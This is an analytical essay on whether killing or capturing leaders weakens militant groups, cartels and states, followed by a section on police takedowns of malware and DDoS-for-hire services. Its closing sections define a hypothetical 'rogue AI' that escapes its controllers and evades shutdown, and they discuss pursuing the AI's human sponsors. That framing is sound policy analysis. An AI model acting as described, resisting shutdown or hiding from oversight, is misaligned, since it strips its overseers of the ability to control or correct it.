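Militants often promise revenge for a dead leader, and sometimes appear to take it. In August 2009 a drone killed Baitullah Mehsud, who led the Pakistani Taliban. That December a Jordanian double agent blew himself up at a CIA base in eastern Afghanistan, killing seven of the agency's officers and contractors. In a video recorded earlier with Mehsud's successor, he called the attack revenge. But the Pakistani Taliban had many other reasons to attack the CIA, and a group can claim revenge for an attack it would have carried out anyway.

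Hepworth (2014), in *Terrorist retaliation?*, looked for signs of revenge by comparing more than 300 attacks by al-Qaeda and related groups before and after the killings of four men: Zarqawi, his successor Abu Ayyub al-Masri, bin Laden, and the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, who was killed in a drone strike in Yemen. In the two months after a death, the groups attacked no more often than before and chose similar methods and targets. In one of his statistical models, the number of deaths per attack fell.

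Two months is a short time for a secret group to prepare a major attack. The bomber at the CIA base struck more than four months after Mehsud died, so a test like Hepworth's would have missed that attack. Hepworth's attack data also come from the Global Terrorism Database, and public databases recorded very few of al-Qaeda in Iraq's attacks in the year Zarqawi died. Hepworth's result makes a quick wave of revenge unlikely, but it can't rule out a single carefully planned attack several months later.

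Rigterink found some signs of retaliation. Groups claimed about 74 per cent more attacks in the month of a successful strike than in the month of a failed one, as might be expected if they were angry or wanted to prove they still existed. But attacks with American victims did not increase, although Americans had killed the leader.

Governments hope instead that a killing will frighten militants everywhere. A research note summarised by PoliSciData argues that removing one group's leader may show other groups how capable and determined the state is. The killing of Osama bin Laden, the world's most wanted man, in May 2011 should have shown this especially clearly. Fisher and Becker (2025), in *Successful for whom?*, grouped countries by their trends in terrorism deaths and checked whether those trends changed after he died. Deaths rose in many but not all countries, including some where they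 had been falling.

Uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, and armed groups exploited the wars that followed in Syria, Libya and Yemen. Those wars would have raised the number of deaths even if bin Laden had lived, so it would be a mistake to blame his killing for that rise. Fisher and Becker's result is more useful as evidence against deterrence, because if his death frightened militants at all, the effect was too small to detect.

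### Recruitment

A killing removes one member and may attract others. Kaplan, Mintz, Mishal and Samban (2005) built a model of this in *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?*, which treats the number of attacks as depending on a "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry them out. The stock grows by recruitment and shrinks when Israel kills or arrests someone. In a simplified version,

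members next month = members now + b + ck − k

where b is the number of people who would have joined anyway, k is the number the government kills, and c is the number of recruits that each killing attracts.

In a hypothetical example, a group has 100 members, the government kills ten of them each month, and five people join each month regardless of the killings.

| Recruits attracted by each killing (c) | Monthly change | Members after a year |
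|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 40 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 88 |
| 1 | +5 | 160 |
| 1.5 | +10 | 220 |
| No killings at all | +5 | 160 |

The group shrinks only if c is below 0.5. If c is between 0.5 and 1, the group grows, but more slowly than if the government had left it alone. The killings make things worse only when c is above 1, so a growing group doesn't prove that they are making things worse.

When Kaplan and his colleagues fitted their model to Israeli data, they estimated that killing suspected terrorists attracted enough recruits to raise the rate of suicide bombings. Bombings still fell between their peak in March 2002 and the end of 2003, which the researchers attributed mainly to arrests. In the example, the table's first row shows the result when a government arrests ten members a month without attracting any recruits.

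Kaplan and his colleagues found that recruitment rose after the deaths of suspected terrorists but not after those of Palestinian civilians. Klein, however, cites research finding that Israeli killings that also hit bystanders led to more suicide bombings than those that hit only their target. The recruitment estimates are also uncertain because Kaplan and his colleagues inferred recruitment from later bombings and never observed anyone joining. If existing members struck back for a dead comrade, the model would count them as new recruits.

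General McChrystal used a much higher value of c. In guidance to his troops in Afghanistan in 2009, he wrote that killing two insurgents out of ten could leave twenty rather than eight, because the dead men's relatives would want revenge. For that to be true, each death must attract six recruits:

10 − 2 + 2c = 20, so c = 6

Six new members for every one killed is far too high as an average for a whole campaign. At that rate, the group in the table would grow from 100 members to 760 in a year. But Al-Qaeda in Iraq shrank under the raids of McChrystal's own task force. The Awakening helped by cutting ordinary recruitment, but that could not have offset so many new members.

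The remark makes more sense as a warning about individual raids. If soldiers go to the wrong house and kill a respected man with thirty male relatives, they could easily make more than six enemies. McChrystal was trying to persuade his troops to avoid civilian deaths, and he said there would be more recruits when civilians died. He evidently didn't believe every killing backfired, since night raids increased greatly under his command.

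In Pakistan's tribal areas, drone strikes seem to have produced few new recruits. Mir found no tangible increase in recruitment, and the militants he interviewed described a shortage of men. A study by Aqil Shah, based mainly on interviews in Pakistan and reviewed by Butt (2019), found that the strikes had no significant effect on local or national recruitment. The strikes certainly angered people, but joining a group that drones were hunting was dangerous. Mir also reports that al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban had trouble taking in even the recruits they could get, because they feared the recruits were spies.

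This evidence comes largely from one heavily watched region, and people may not tell an interviewer why they or their relatives took up arms. Where a group can train newcomers safely, the same anger might produce many more fighters. Rigterink also tested whether strikes that killed more civilians led to more attacks. She found that attacks, if anything, fell, but she doesn't treat this as proof because attacks were already following a different trend before those strikes.

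### Mexico's drug cartels

The Mexican government began pursuing cartel leaders on a large scale in December 2006. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles, Díaz-Cayeros and Magaloni, 2015) compares changes in violence in places where the government caught or killed leaders with changes elsewhere. It also uses synthetic controls, which combine several unaffected places into one whose earlier record of violence closely matches that of the affected place.

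Violence increased after the government removed a leader. Most of the rise in killings connected to the drug trade came within six months, but homicides among the rest of the population stayed high for longer. Removing a lieutenant seemed to increase violence only in municipalities on the transport network, which makes sense if the fighting is over routes.

When a cartel loses its leader, its smuggling routes are just as valuable to whoever takes them over, so rivals have a reason to attack and his lieutenants have a reason to fight each other. Militants also fight over succession, as the Pakistani Taliban did after Mehsud's death, but a militant commander who breaks away may lose the cause and the reputation that attracted his followers, while a trafficker can keep his customers. A trafficker who loses his share of the drug trade can also turn to kidnapping and extortion, which would help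 to explain the lasting rise in other homicides.

Recruitment probably works differently in cartels too. People join them largely for money, so a leader's death opens a position more than it creates a grievance. An arrest opens the same position, so the government can't expect arrests to solve this problem as Kaplan and his colleagues thought they did in Israel.

The Mexican homicide figures also cover violence by more groups than most studies of militants do. They include people killed by the weakened cartel's rivals, while Rigterink counted only attacks by the group that had lost its leader and, separately, by its affiliates. Homicides in a city could therefore rise after a kingpin's arrest even if his own cartel became less violent.

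## Why some groups survive the loss of leaders

Most of the groups in the statistical studies carried on after losing a leader, but some did not, and averages can't explain the difference. In addition to their figures, Price offers a theory of why militant groups find it hard to replace a leader, and Jordan offers one of why many manage it anyway.

### Why succession is hard

Price argues that removing a leader does real damage only if he matters to the group and the group struggles to replace him. Price thinks both are usually true of militant groups, because they are violent, secret and held together by values rather than money.

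Shared danger makes violent groups close-knit, and research on other organisations suggests that very close-knit groups are especially unstable when the leader changes. A militant leader also has no legal authority over his followers and relies instead on charisma, which he can't pass on to a deputy.

The leader of a secret group has two reasons not to prepare for his own death or capture. If he writes down how the group works, the police may find the papers, and if he trains a deputy to run it, the deputy may try to seize power. Some leaders have been terrified of their own men. Sabri al-Banna, the Palestinian militant known as Abu Nidal, ordered the murder of 170 followers in one night because he thought they were traitors.

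Removing drug traffickers has achieved little because, Price argues, a cartel can attract a new boss with money. A group built on beliefs needs a leader who can persuade people to risk their lives for those beliefs. After West German police caught Andreas Baader, the leader of the left-wing Red Army Faction, his successors may have been better organisers, but none had his control over the group. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, followed its founder's mixture of Buddhism and Christian prophecies of the apocalypse. It lost more than 90 per cent of its members in the 1990s, after his arrest.

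The argument that secrecy makes leaders hard to replace is the weakest of the three. Shapiro and Siegel found that many militant groups keep files and have several levels of authority. A group with middle managers and records such as expense claims can replace its leader more easily.

### Bureaucracy, support and ideology

In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, Jordan (2014) argued that bureaucracy and popular support help groups survive the loss of their leaders. Her 2019 book added ideology as a third source of resilience.

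In a bureaucratic group, departments have their own tasks and members know who takes over when someone is lost. Popular support brings recruits, money and hiding places. Ideology helps a group survive when people don't need the leader to explain it. Separatists want their own state whoever leads them, and a religious group can draw on beliefs its community already holds. A small Marxist group, however, may depend on one man's reading of Marx.

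For the book, Jordan collected 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016 in which a state killed or arrested a leader. She found that groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to end than groups that hadn't. This is more cautious than her earlier claim that losing a leader sometimes helps a group survive. Large, old, Islamist and separatist groups were the least likely to fall apart or become less active, and the most active groups attacked more often afterwards. In the first year after a loss, Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as others to resume their attacks. Losing the top leader reduced activity more than losing one of his senior colleagues.

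In her older data, groups with 500 to 1,000 members that had lost a leader collapsed 46 per cent less often than groups of the same size that hadn't, she wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2011. But long-lived groups distort that comparison, as they do her overall percentages from the time.

Price's and Jordan's theories overlap more than they seem to. Price borrows an idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who described how followers can transfer their loyalty from a charismatic person to the office he holds. Price expects the loss of a leader to do more harm before this transfer has happened, and most of the groups Jordan finds resilient have already made it. Both also find older groups harder to break, and Jordan's explanation is that they have had time to build a bureaucracy. The main disagreement is over how many groups reach this stage.

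### Recognising a resilient group in advance

A government can use Jordan's theory only if it can recognise a resilient group before targeting its leader. Clandestine groups hide their structure, and people living under an armed group may not tell a pollster what they think of it. If analysts decide that a group must have been bureaucratic because it survived, no case could count against the theory.

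Even size, which Jordan's statistics use as a rough sign of bureaucracy, is hard to measure. Rowlands and Kilberg (2011), in *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership*, struggled to get yearly figures, so they used each group's peak size instead. Groups with a higher peak were slightly more likely to end in any given year, the opposite of what they and Jordan expected. The result is preliminary, and a group may be long past its peak when it loses its leader.

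They also tried to measure structure directly by sorting more than 300 groups into four types. The two loosest types were nearly five percentage points more likely to end in a given year, which fits Jordan's view that organisation makes groups durable. In hub-and-spoke groups, which have a clear leader but rely on local commanders, attacks fell by up to almost 90 per cent in the year after the group lost its leader. Bureaucratic groups showed no reliable change after a leader's capture once the model accounted for their earlier activity. This also supports Jordan, although some of these estimates rest on very few cases.

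The classification of groups is open to dispute, however. Rowlands and Kilberg evidently classed Peru's Shining Path as a hub-and-spoke group, while Jordan describes it as a bureaucracy during the same period. If scholars can't agree on the structure of such a well-studied group years later, an intelligence officer will find it much harder to judge the structure of one still in hiding.

Megan Stewart, a political scientist who reviewed Jordan's book for Tankel's roundtable, points out that most of Jordan's cases come from just nine groups, many of them Islamist or separatist. Repeated attacks by states may have made these groups resilient by pushing them to guard their leaders and plan successions. If so, ideology explains less of their resilience, and a long manhunt may make a group better at surviving it. Stewart adds that insurgencies that hold territory are typically large and bureaucratic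 and provide social services. Jordan's result may therefore mostly show that insurgencies are harder to break than small terrorist cells.

Famous survivors can't show by themselves whether losing a leader makes a group more likely to end. Hezbollah and Shining Path lost their leaders in 1992, the PKK in 1999, Hamas in 2004 and the Islamic State in 2019, when each group was roughly ten to seventeen years old. By Price's formula, losing a leader at that age multiplies a group's rate of ending by between 2.5 and 4.2. If each group would otherwise have had a 4 per cent chance of ending within a year, then even if Price is exactly right, the chance that all five would survive the year is about 50 per cent. Their histories are more useful for showing how groups cope with the loss.

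### Shining Path after Guzmán

By Price's reasoning, Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán, was close to an ideal target when Peruvian police caught him in Lima in September 1992. The group's doctrine was his own version of Marxism. He was so afraid of a coup that he surrounded himself with female lieutenants and prepared none of them to take command.

Jordan thinks Shining Path withstood Guzmán's capture because by 1992 its doctrine and chain of command were too well established to depend on him, and it still had a lot of popular support. She dates the significant fall in its activity to 1999, when Peruvian forces caught Óscar Ramírez Durand, who had led those still fighting. But she also writes that the group had already lost many members and was in decline by then. Something earlier must have started that decline, and Guzmán's capture is the obvious candidate. Among the hub-and-spoke groups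 in Rowlands and Kilberg's data, attacks fell from an average of 53 before the loss of a leader to fewer than 8 afterwards, and Shining Path accounted for much of the drop.

Guzmán also harmed the group after his capture. In 1993 he called for peace talks from prison, and his followers split between those who obeyed him and those who kept fighting under Ramírez Durand. Killing him would have prevented that call and given those who kept fighting a martyr.

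Peru also had the advantage of peasant patrols against Shining Path in much of the highlands, many of them formed before Guzmán's arrest. Jordan is therefore right to stress lost support but may overstate how much support the group had in 1992. A remnant was still fighting in the coca-growing valleys when Guzmán died in prison in 2021.

### The PKK's captive leader

Turkey's capture of Abdullah Öcalan in February 1999 also looked decisive. *Leadership decapitation in civil war* (Erdoğdu, 2025) argues that the important difference between capture and killing is that a prisoner can go on leading.

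A captured leader has to find out whether his group still obeys him and convince the government that it does. He can do both by giving an order that demands sacrifice. In August 1999 Öcalan told the PKK to stop fighting and leave Turkey. Most of its fighters left, although many were appalled and Turkish troops killed close to 500 of them during the withdrawal. Thousands of members quit. Öcalan also told several senior members to give themselves up as a gesture of goodwill, and Turkey arrested all fifteen who returned.

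The government now held Öcalan, whose weakened group followed his orders, but it refused to negotiate. He had little left to offer, and commanders in the mountains were likely to grow more independent of him over time. He therefore backed the members who wanted to resume the war, against a popular faction that included his brother, and the ceasefire ended in June 2004. When the government began talks in 2006, it had to deal with both Öcalan and the commanders outside prison, and either could block an agreement. The talks collapsed in 2011 and again in 2015.

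Erdoğdu concludes that the arrest helped efforts to end the conflict in the short run but hindered them later. Because he built his theory from this case, he can't also use the case to test it, and much of the later harm followed from Turkey's refusal to talk when Öcalan was offering the most. In February 2025 Öcalan called on the PKK to disband, and in May it announced that it would. That July a group of its fighters burned their weapons in northern Iraq. Disarming the whole movement is harder than making an announcement, but Öcalan could make the call only because he was alive, and no other leader's call would have carried the same weight.

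Erdoğdu expects imprisoned leaders to keep the most influence if they are charismatic founders who ran their groups personally. Price considers the same men the hardest to replace. Killing one of them may do the most damage to his group, but it also removes the person best able to order its members to stop fighting.

### Hezbollah and Hamas

An Israeli air strike killed Abbas Musawi, the leader of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, in February 1992. Hezbollah was about ten years old, a vulnerable age under both theories. Under his successor, Hassan Nasrallah, it became the most powerful armed group in the region and fought Israel to a stalemate in 2006, as The New Indian Express recounts. Nasrallah was a better leader than most, and an attacker can't know in advance whether a successor will be. Hezbollah also had money and weapons from Iran. Price excludes state-sponsored groups from his description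 of how free militant leaders are, and Jordan leaves them out of her study, so neither theory explains much about how a sponsor can hold a group together while it changes leaders.

In the 2024 war, Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Nasrallah, and nearly all his deputies. Early research by Jordan, cited by Rowlands and Kilberg, had found that groups fell apart every time they lost both their leader and their senior commanders, but Hezbollah survived, and Naim Qassem, a surviving deputy, took over. For more than a year the group rarely answered Israeli strikes, but it resumed missile and drone attacks days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. It had clearly lost a great deal of capability, partly because of the leaders' deaths, but also because it had lost many fighters and, when the Syrian government fell in December 2024, its supply route through Syria.

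Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, has survived the loss of leaders more often than almost any other group. Jordan counts 40 arrests and 41 killings of its leaders between 1988 and 2014. Israel killed Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, in the spring of 2004 and his successor, Abdul Aziz al-Rantisi, less than a month later. Less than two years after that, Hamas won the Palestinian elections. Jordan thinks anger at the killings increased support for Hamas, although voters were also tired of the corruption of its rival, Fatah. She allows that killing key leaders may have made Hamas's attacks less lethal, even as the group carried out more of them.

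Israel repeated the pattern in May 2026, when it killed Izz al-Din al-Haddad, the head of Hamas's military wing, and then his replacement, Mohammed Odeh, within about two weeks. Mohammed Deif had run the wing for some two decades before Israel killed him in July 2024. His successor lasted ten months, Haddad about a year and Odeh a matter of days. If Hamas takes a week to replace each chief, the post is empty 2 per cent of the time when chiefs last a year and a third of the time when they last two weeks. Neither theory covers losses this rapid. A chain of command helps a group only if the people further down it are still alive and have had time to learn the job.

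Hamas had not given up by late May. Nasser Khdour, of the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, told the newspaper that such killings alone were unlikely to make it disarm or accept having no role in Gaza. Hamas could be losing its ability to fight a war while keeping enough men and support to refuse Israel's terms.

### The Islamic State's replaceable caliphs

The Islamic State has tried harder than most groups to make its leader replaceable. Craig Whiteside, in Tankel's roundtable, traces this to the death of Zarqawi in 2006. The group then set requirements for its leader, including religious training, long service and descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe, and avoided choosing men with a public following. Members and foreign branches could then be loyal to the office of leader.

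| Leader | Took over | Lost | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi | 2010 | October 2019 | Blew himself up during an American raid |
| Abu Ibrahim al-Qurashi | October 2019 | February 2022 | Blew himself up during an American raid |
| Abu al-Hasan al-Qurashi | March 2022 | October 2022 | Died fighting Syrian rebels |
| Abu al-Hussein al-Qurashi | November 2022 | 2023 | Turkey and the group give different accounts |

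After Baghdadi's death, the group announced his successor only by an alias, and none of its foreign branches withdrew their allegiance. The United States tried to discredit the successor by publishing his real name and the records of an interrogation years earlier in which he had informed on other members. When the fourth leader in the table died, the group named a fifth, Abu Hafs al-Qurashi.

Before Baghdadi died, Jordan predicted that the group would replace him easily and recover quickly. She was right about the succession, but the recovery is much harder to see, because the group has not regained the territory it ruled in Iraq and Syria and has done much of its fighting since his death in Africa. However, it lost that territory in ground wars, mostly while Baghdadi was still alive. Anonymity also makes it hard for a caliph to inspire recruits, and the shrinking reigns in the table suggest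 that it has not kept him safe.

### When a state loses its leader

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hours of their war on the country. His son Mojtaba replaced him, and nearly seven months later the government was still working, according to *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026). As Pape points out in *Killing an enemy leader often escalates conflict and chaos*, Iran had prepared chains of successors several people deep. A state can plan like this because its offices, salaries and rules of succession already exist in the open. A clandestine group that drew up such a list would risk giving the police their next targets. A state is therefore much less likely than a militant group to fall apart when its leader dies, and the attacker has to hope instead that the successor will behave differently.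 Yeganeh notes that Nicolás Maduro's replacement in Venezuela put up only token resistance to American demands. Mojtaba Khamenei, however, seems even less willing to compromise than his father.

### Dead men's ranks

In May 2026 American and Nigerian forces killed a man known as Abu Bilal al-Minuki in the Lake Chad region, and President Trump called him the Islamic State's second in command worldwide. Thurston doubts this in *"Abu-Bilal al-Minuki" and the Structural Ambiguities of Killing Top Jihadists*. The American military's press release also called him number two in its title, but the text described him as an adviser on media, money and weapons. A UN report in 2024 had described him as the head of a regional office that moved fighters, fuel and equipment around West Africa, which was an important job but far from running the whole organisation.

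Nigeria's army had already announced his death in 2024. After the new operation, it said the earlier announcement had referred to the death of another man with the same name, which is possible because militants in the area often share aliases. Officials also announced the death of Abubakar Shekau, the leader of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, several times over more than a decade, until soldiers stopped believing them.

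A dead militant's rank can be exaggerated without anyone lying. A government that risked its soldiers to kill him wants the result to look worthwhile, and it is often the source of the evidence for his importance. Journalists repeat the rank it reports, and researchers who build their lists from news reports copy it.

Suppose that losing a top leader ends a group within two years in 20 per cent of cases, and losing a regional manager does so in 5 per cent. If four in ten of the "top leaders" on a researcher's list were really regional managers, the researcher will find a rate of 14 per cent and underestimate the effect of losing a top leader. False reports of death cause a similar error in comparisons of hits and misses, because researchers count some misses as hits. Officials can also bias the record the other way if they wait until a group has collapsed and then describe the last man they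 caught as its leader.

Inflated ranks also make groups look more resilient than they are. A group that keeps fighting after losing three "second-in-commands" in two years seems tough, but it may have lost only three middle managers. Thurston notes that officials and analysts often describe the same man as both vital and easy to replace. Researchers can avoid some of this distortion by using only descriptions from before the man died, such as the UN's account of al-Minuki, or by checking names against an independent list of leaders, as Rigterink did.

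## Pursuing the people behind harmful software

Arresting every member of a militant group ends it, but a criminal gang that infects other people's computers also depends on machines that may keep working while its members are in prison. Police therefore combine arrests with takedowns, which are coordinated operations to seize or disable the servers, domains and accounts on which harmful software runs.

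Of the cases that have been measured, the gangs that operate harmful software most closely resemble the human sponsors of a rogue AI, meaning the people, groups or states that run, fund, house or protect it. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of those responsible for it and resists or evades shutdown. Governments have little experience of hunting such sponsors, but they have pursued the operators of harmful software for well over a decade.

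### How a takedown works

In June 2026, police and Microsoft attacked two programs that criminals often used together: Amadey, which lets other harmful software into a computer, and StealC, which steals passwords. The attack was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign supported by the EU's police agency, Europol, and its judicial agency, Eurojust.

Investigators begin by mapping the network. Infected computers contact control servers for instructions, so analysts can take the software apart to find the servers' addresses. Microsoft disrupted more than 200 control servers and identified over 18,000 victims' computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026). Microsoft also found that StealC and Amadey relied on the same infrastructure, although different criminals had written them.

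The police then need legal authority in every country where they plan to act, because a Dutch judge cannot order a raid in Germany. Eurojust brought the authorities together to plan the operation, according to its *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). In the United States, the shared infrastructure let Microsoft's lawyers treat both programs as one conspiracy under a racketeering law, ITPro's *‘This operation marked a shift in strategy’* reported.

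The seizures have to happen at almost the same time, or an operator who loses one server will move the rest. Once police control a domain, they can point it at their own server, so infected computers connect to that instead of the gang's. The June action disabled 326 servers and 142 domains, including some used by a third program, SocGholish, which spread through fake browser updates.

Victims' machines are still infected at this point, and a gang that regained contact could use them again. Authorities cleaned 14,971 websites that had been spreading SocGholish, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* (2026). American courts can also let the government delete software from machines it doesn't own. In November 2026 officials used this power to remove Gootloader, a program that had led to ransomware attacks on at least 44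 American victims, from over 100 servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

Finally, police try to name and arrest the operators, often using records from the seized servers. They frequently get no further than the names.

### Emotet and LockBit

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners, and its operators sold other gangs access to it. Police took control of its servers in January 2021 after a two-year investigation in eight countries, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’* explains that police redirected victims' computers to their own machines. That April,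 they used this control to remove the software. Ukrainian police identified two participants, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021).

Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of it on computers TrickBot already controlled. Emotet had lost its machines in the takedown, but people who had the code were still free and could use a partner's machines. Emotet went quiet again in the spring of 2023, without another takedown.

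LockBit rented ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, for a share of the ransoms. In February 2024 a British-led operation seized 34 of its servers and took over its website. When affiliates logged in, police greeted them by their usernames. LockBit had a new site within a week. In May, Britain, the United States and Australia named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader and imposed sanctions on him. British police said LockBit had 69 active affiliates, down from 194 before the takedown, and its monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent.

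The police were judging their own operation, and some affiliates probably moved to rival gangs. LockBit also released a new version of its software in September 2025. Still, the damage seems to have lasted much longer than the week its website was down. Affiliates who have seen their usernames on a police screen may not want to come back, even though a gang can rent new servers in a day.

### The rounds of Operation Endgame

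Operation Endgame has returned to the same kinds of software repeatedly since 2024.

| Round | Servers | Domains | Action against people or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants, €3.5 million seized |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | One arrest, in Greece |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | Over €41 million in cryptocurrency restricted |
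| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | No arrests or charges |

The figures for 2024 come from Fortune (2024), those for May 2025 from BornCity's *Operations Endgame, DanaBot-Net and Raptor disrupt infrastructure for ransomware attacks and more*, and those for November 2025 from Eurojust. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) gives the server and domain counts for the latest round.

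Like the number of night raids in Iraq, these totals measure activity and don't show whether crime fell. Some of the later rounds were necessary because earlier targets had recovered. The May 2025 round targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the previous year's takedowns, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*.

StealC recovered even faster. After it lost its servers in June 2026, its operators rebuilt its network with Virtualine, a "bulletproof" hosting company, which shields criminal customers from complaints and police requests. The FBI seized Virtualine in October, and in November police dismantled more than 100 StealC servers, according to Martin (2026) in *European authorities take down StealC malware servers for second time this year*. Again, the people who could rebuild StealC appear to be free.

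### Measuring the effect on attacks for hire

The best measurements come from a pettier crime, the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Many of the attacks bounce traffic off badly configured machines, so researchers can set up decoy machines and count the attacks each week.

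Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used five years of such records, along with the running totals that the services advertise. They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, in essence as

log(expected attacks) = trend + season + β × (1 during an intervention, 0 otherwise)

so that the change in attacks is exp(β) − 1. For the FBI's seizures in December 2018, β was −0.393, which is a fall of 32 per cent.

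| Event | Fall in attacks | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its market for attack services, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the service vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close the largest service, Webstresser, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other police actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
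| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for unusual drops and then matched them to events in the news. There were so many arrests and court cases that a chance drop could easily fall near one. The December 2018 result is the most convincing, because the services' own totals fell at the same time and several services disappeared.

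In December 2022 police seized 49 domains in a larger operation against 48 services, about half of those then operating. They seized 13 more domains in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four sets of attack records and the traffic to the seized domains, which now led to a page the researchers ran.

Of the 48 services, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. A typical returning service was therefore offline for less than 1 per cent of the 142 days between the two operations. But the returning sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, so the damage went well beyond the lost hours. All 11 services hit in May 2023 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours.

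The December seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, for at most about six weeks. The May seizures had no clear effect. The December estimate may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the four sets of records also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues had worked with the police on the operation, which makes their disappointing findings more credible.

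The larger operation had the shorter effect, perhaps because closing many small services mattered less than closing the few that most customers used. In 2018 the FBI closed two of the three largest services, and attacks started growing again only when one of them returned the following March. The two largest services in 2022, which claimed over half of all reported attacks, survived both waves.

Operators can also prepare for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one service seized in December 2018 was back within three days, on a domain registered that June and left unused until the takedown. Keeping a spare domain is easier than training a deputy, because a deputy may betray the leader or try to replace him.

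DDoS-for-hire services still had many customers in April 2026, when police in 21 countries closed 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026).

### Arrest, exposure, sanctions and seizure

Seizing infrastructure and arresting operators are better used together. Seizures work immediately and don't require police to catch anyone, but the gang can buy replacements. An arrest removes a person who might rebuild, but does little to deter others. According to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's summary of the 2019 research, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks. Collier and colleagues leave open whether arrests strengthen a takedown, but point out that an arrest should stop the same operator from starting again the next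 day.

Exposure works by making users afraid and less trusting of attack services. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets grew faster than before. This compares only two countries, but the advertisements cost just a few thousand pounds. In 2022 the agency also set up fake attack services that warned anyone who registered. Visits to them largely stopped within about a week of their peak, but users of hacking forums began to warn each other about police traps.

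Financial pressure can hurt a service without closing it. Collier and colleagues cite research which found that after vDOS lost access to PayPal, only 11 per cent of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. The service probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

Sanctions bar people in the countries that impose them from paying or trading with the person named. The United States imposed them on Evil Corp, a Russian gang, in December 2019, which made American victims reluctant to pay it. Evil Corp responded by renaming its ransomware and later used LockBit's, so that victims would not know whom they were paying. Europol still linked the gang to the SocGholish malware in June 2026. The sanctions had evidently made its business harder without ending it. No study has measured the effect of sanctions as carefully as that of seizing attack services, so it is much less certain.

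### Operators beyond the reach of arrest

Police made the four arrests of May 2024 in Ukraine and Armenia, Fortune reported. Many leading operators live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens and has generally left such operators alone if they attack only foreigners. Like the Taliban leaders in Pakistan, they can plan and recover where their pursuers can't follow. Some also have well-connected protectors. British police said in 2024 that a former Russian intelligence officer had used his connections to shield Evil Corp, a gang led by his son-in-law.

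Collier and colleagues found that the Webstresser arrests had a strong effect in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia, and suggested Russia's attitude to extradition as a reason. The evidence is weak. The estimated 16 per cent fall in Russia could have been chance, but so could the 10 per cent fall in Britain, where police made some of the arrests. The study also counted attacks by the victim's country, assuming that attackers usually choose targets in their own country.

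Sanctuary protects the people behind harmful software better than it protects their machines. A man in Moscow may rent servers in Frankfurt because they are fast and reliable, and German police can seize them without his government's help. He can switch to a host in a friendlier country, but police may still be able to act against the domain names and payment services he uses.

He is safe only while he stays at home and remains useful, or at least harmless, to his hosts. Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, an alleged LockBit developer, in August 2024 and later extradited him to the United States. In January 2022 Russia itself arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended.

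### What follows for the sponsors of a rogue AI

A rogue AI's sponsor would have a name, a bank account and a home, so police could use familiar methods. In June 2026, investigators who closed a cryptocurrency laundering service arrested two alleged administrators and seized more than 80 vehicles and several properties, according to eucrim's *Takedown of Major Cryptocurrency Laundering Service “AudiA6”* (2026). A sponsor who rents computers for an AI also leaves contracts and payment records. If he is the only link to the hidden machines, following him for a while, as with bin Laden's courier, may be more useful than arresting him at once.

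Police can't arrest a state that sponsors harmful software, and its officials may never travel to a country where they could be arrested. The realistic options are then seizing machines abroad, sanctions and diplomatic pressure.

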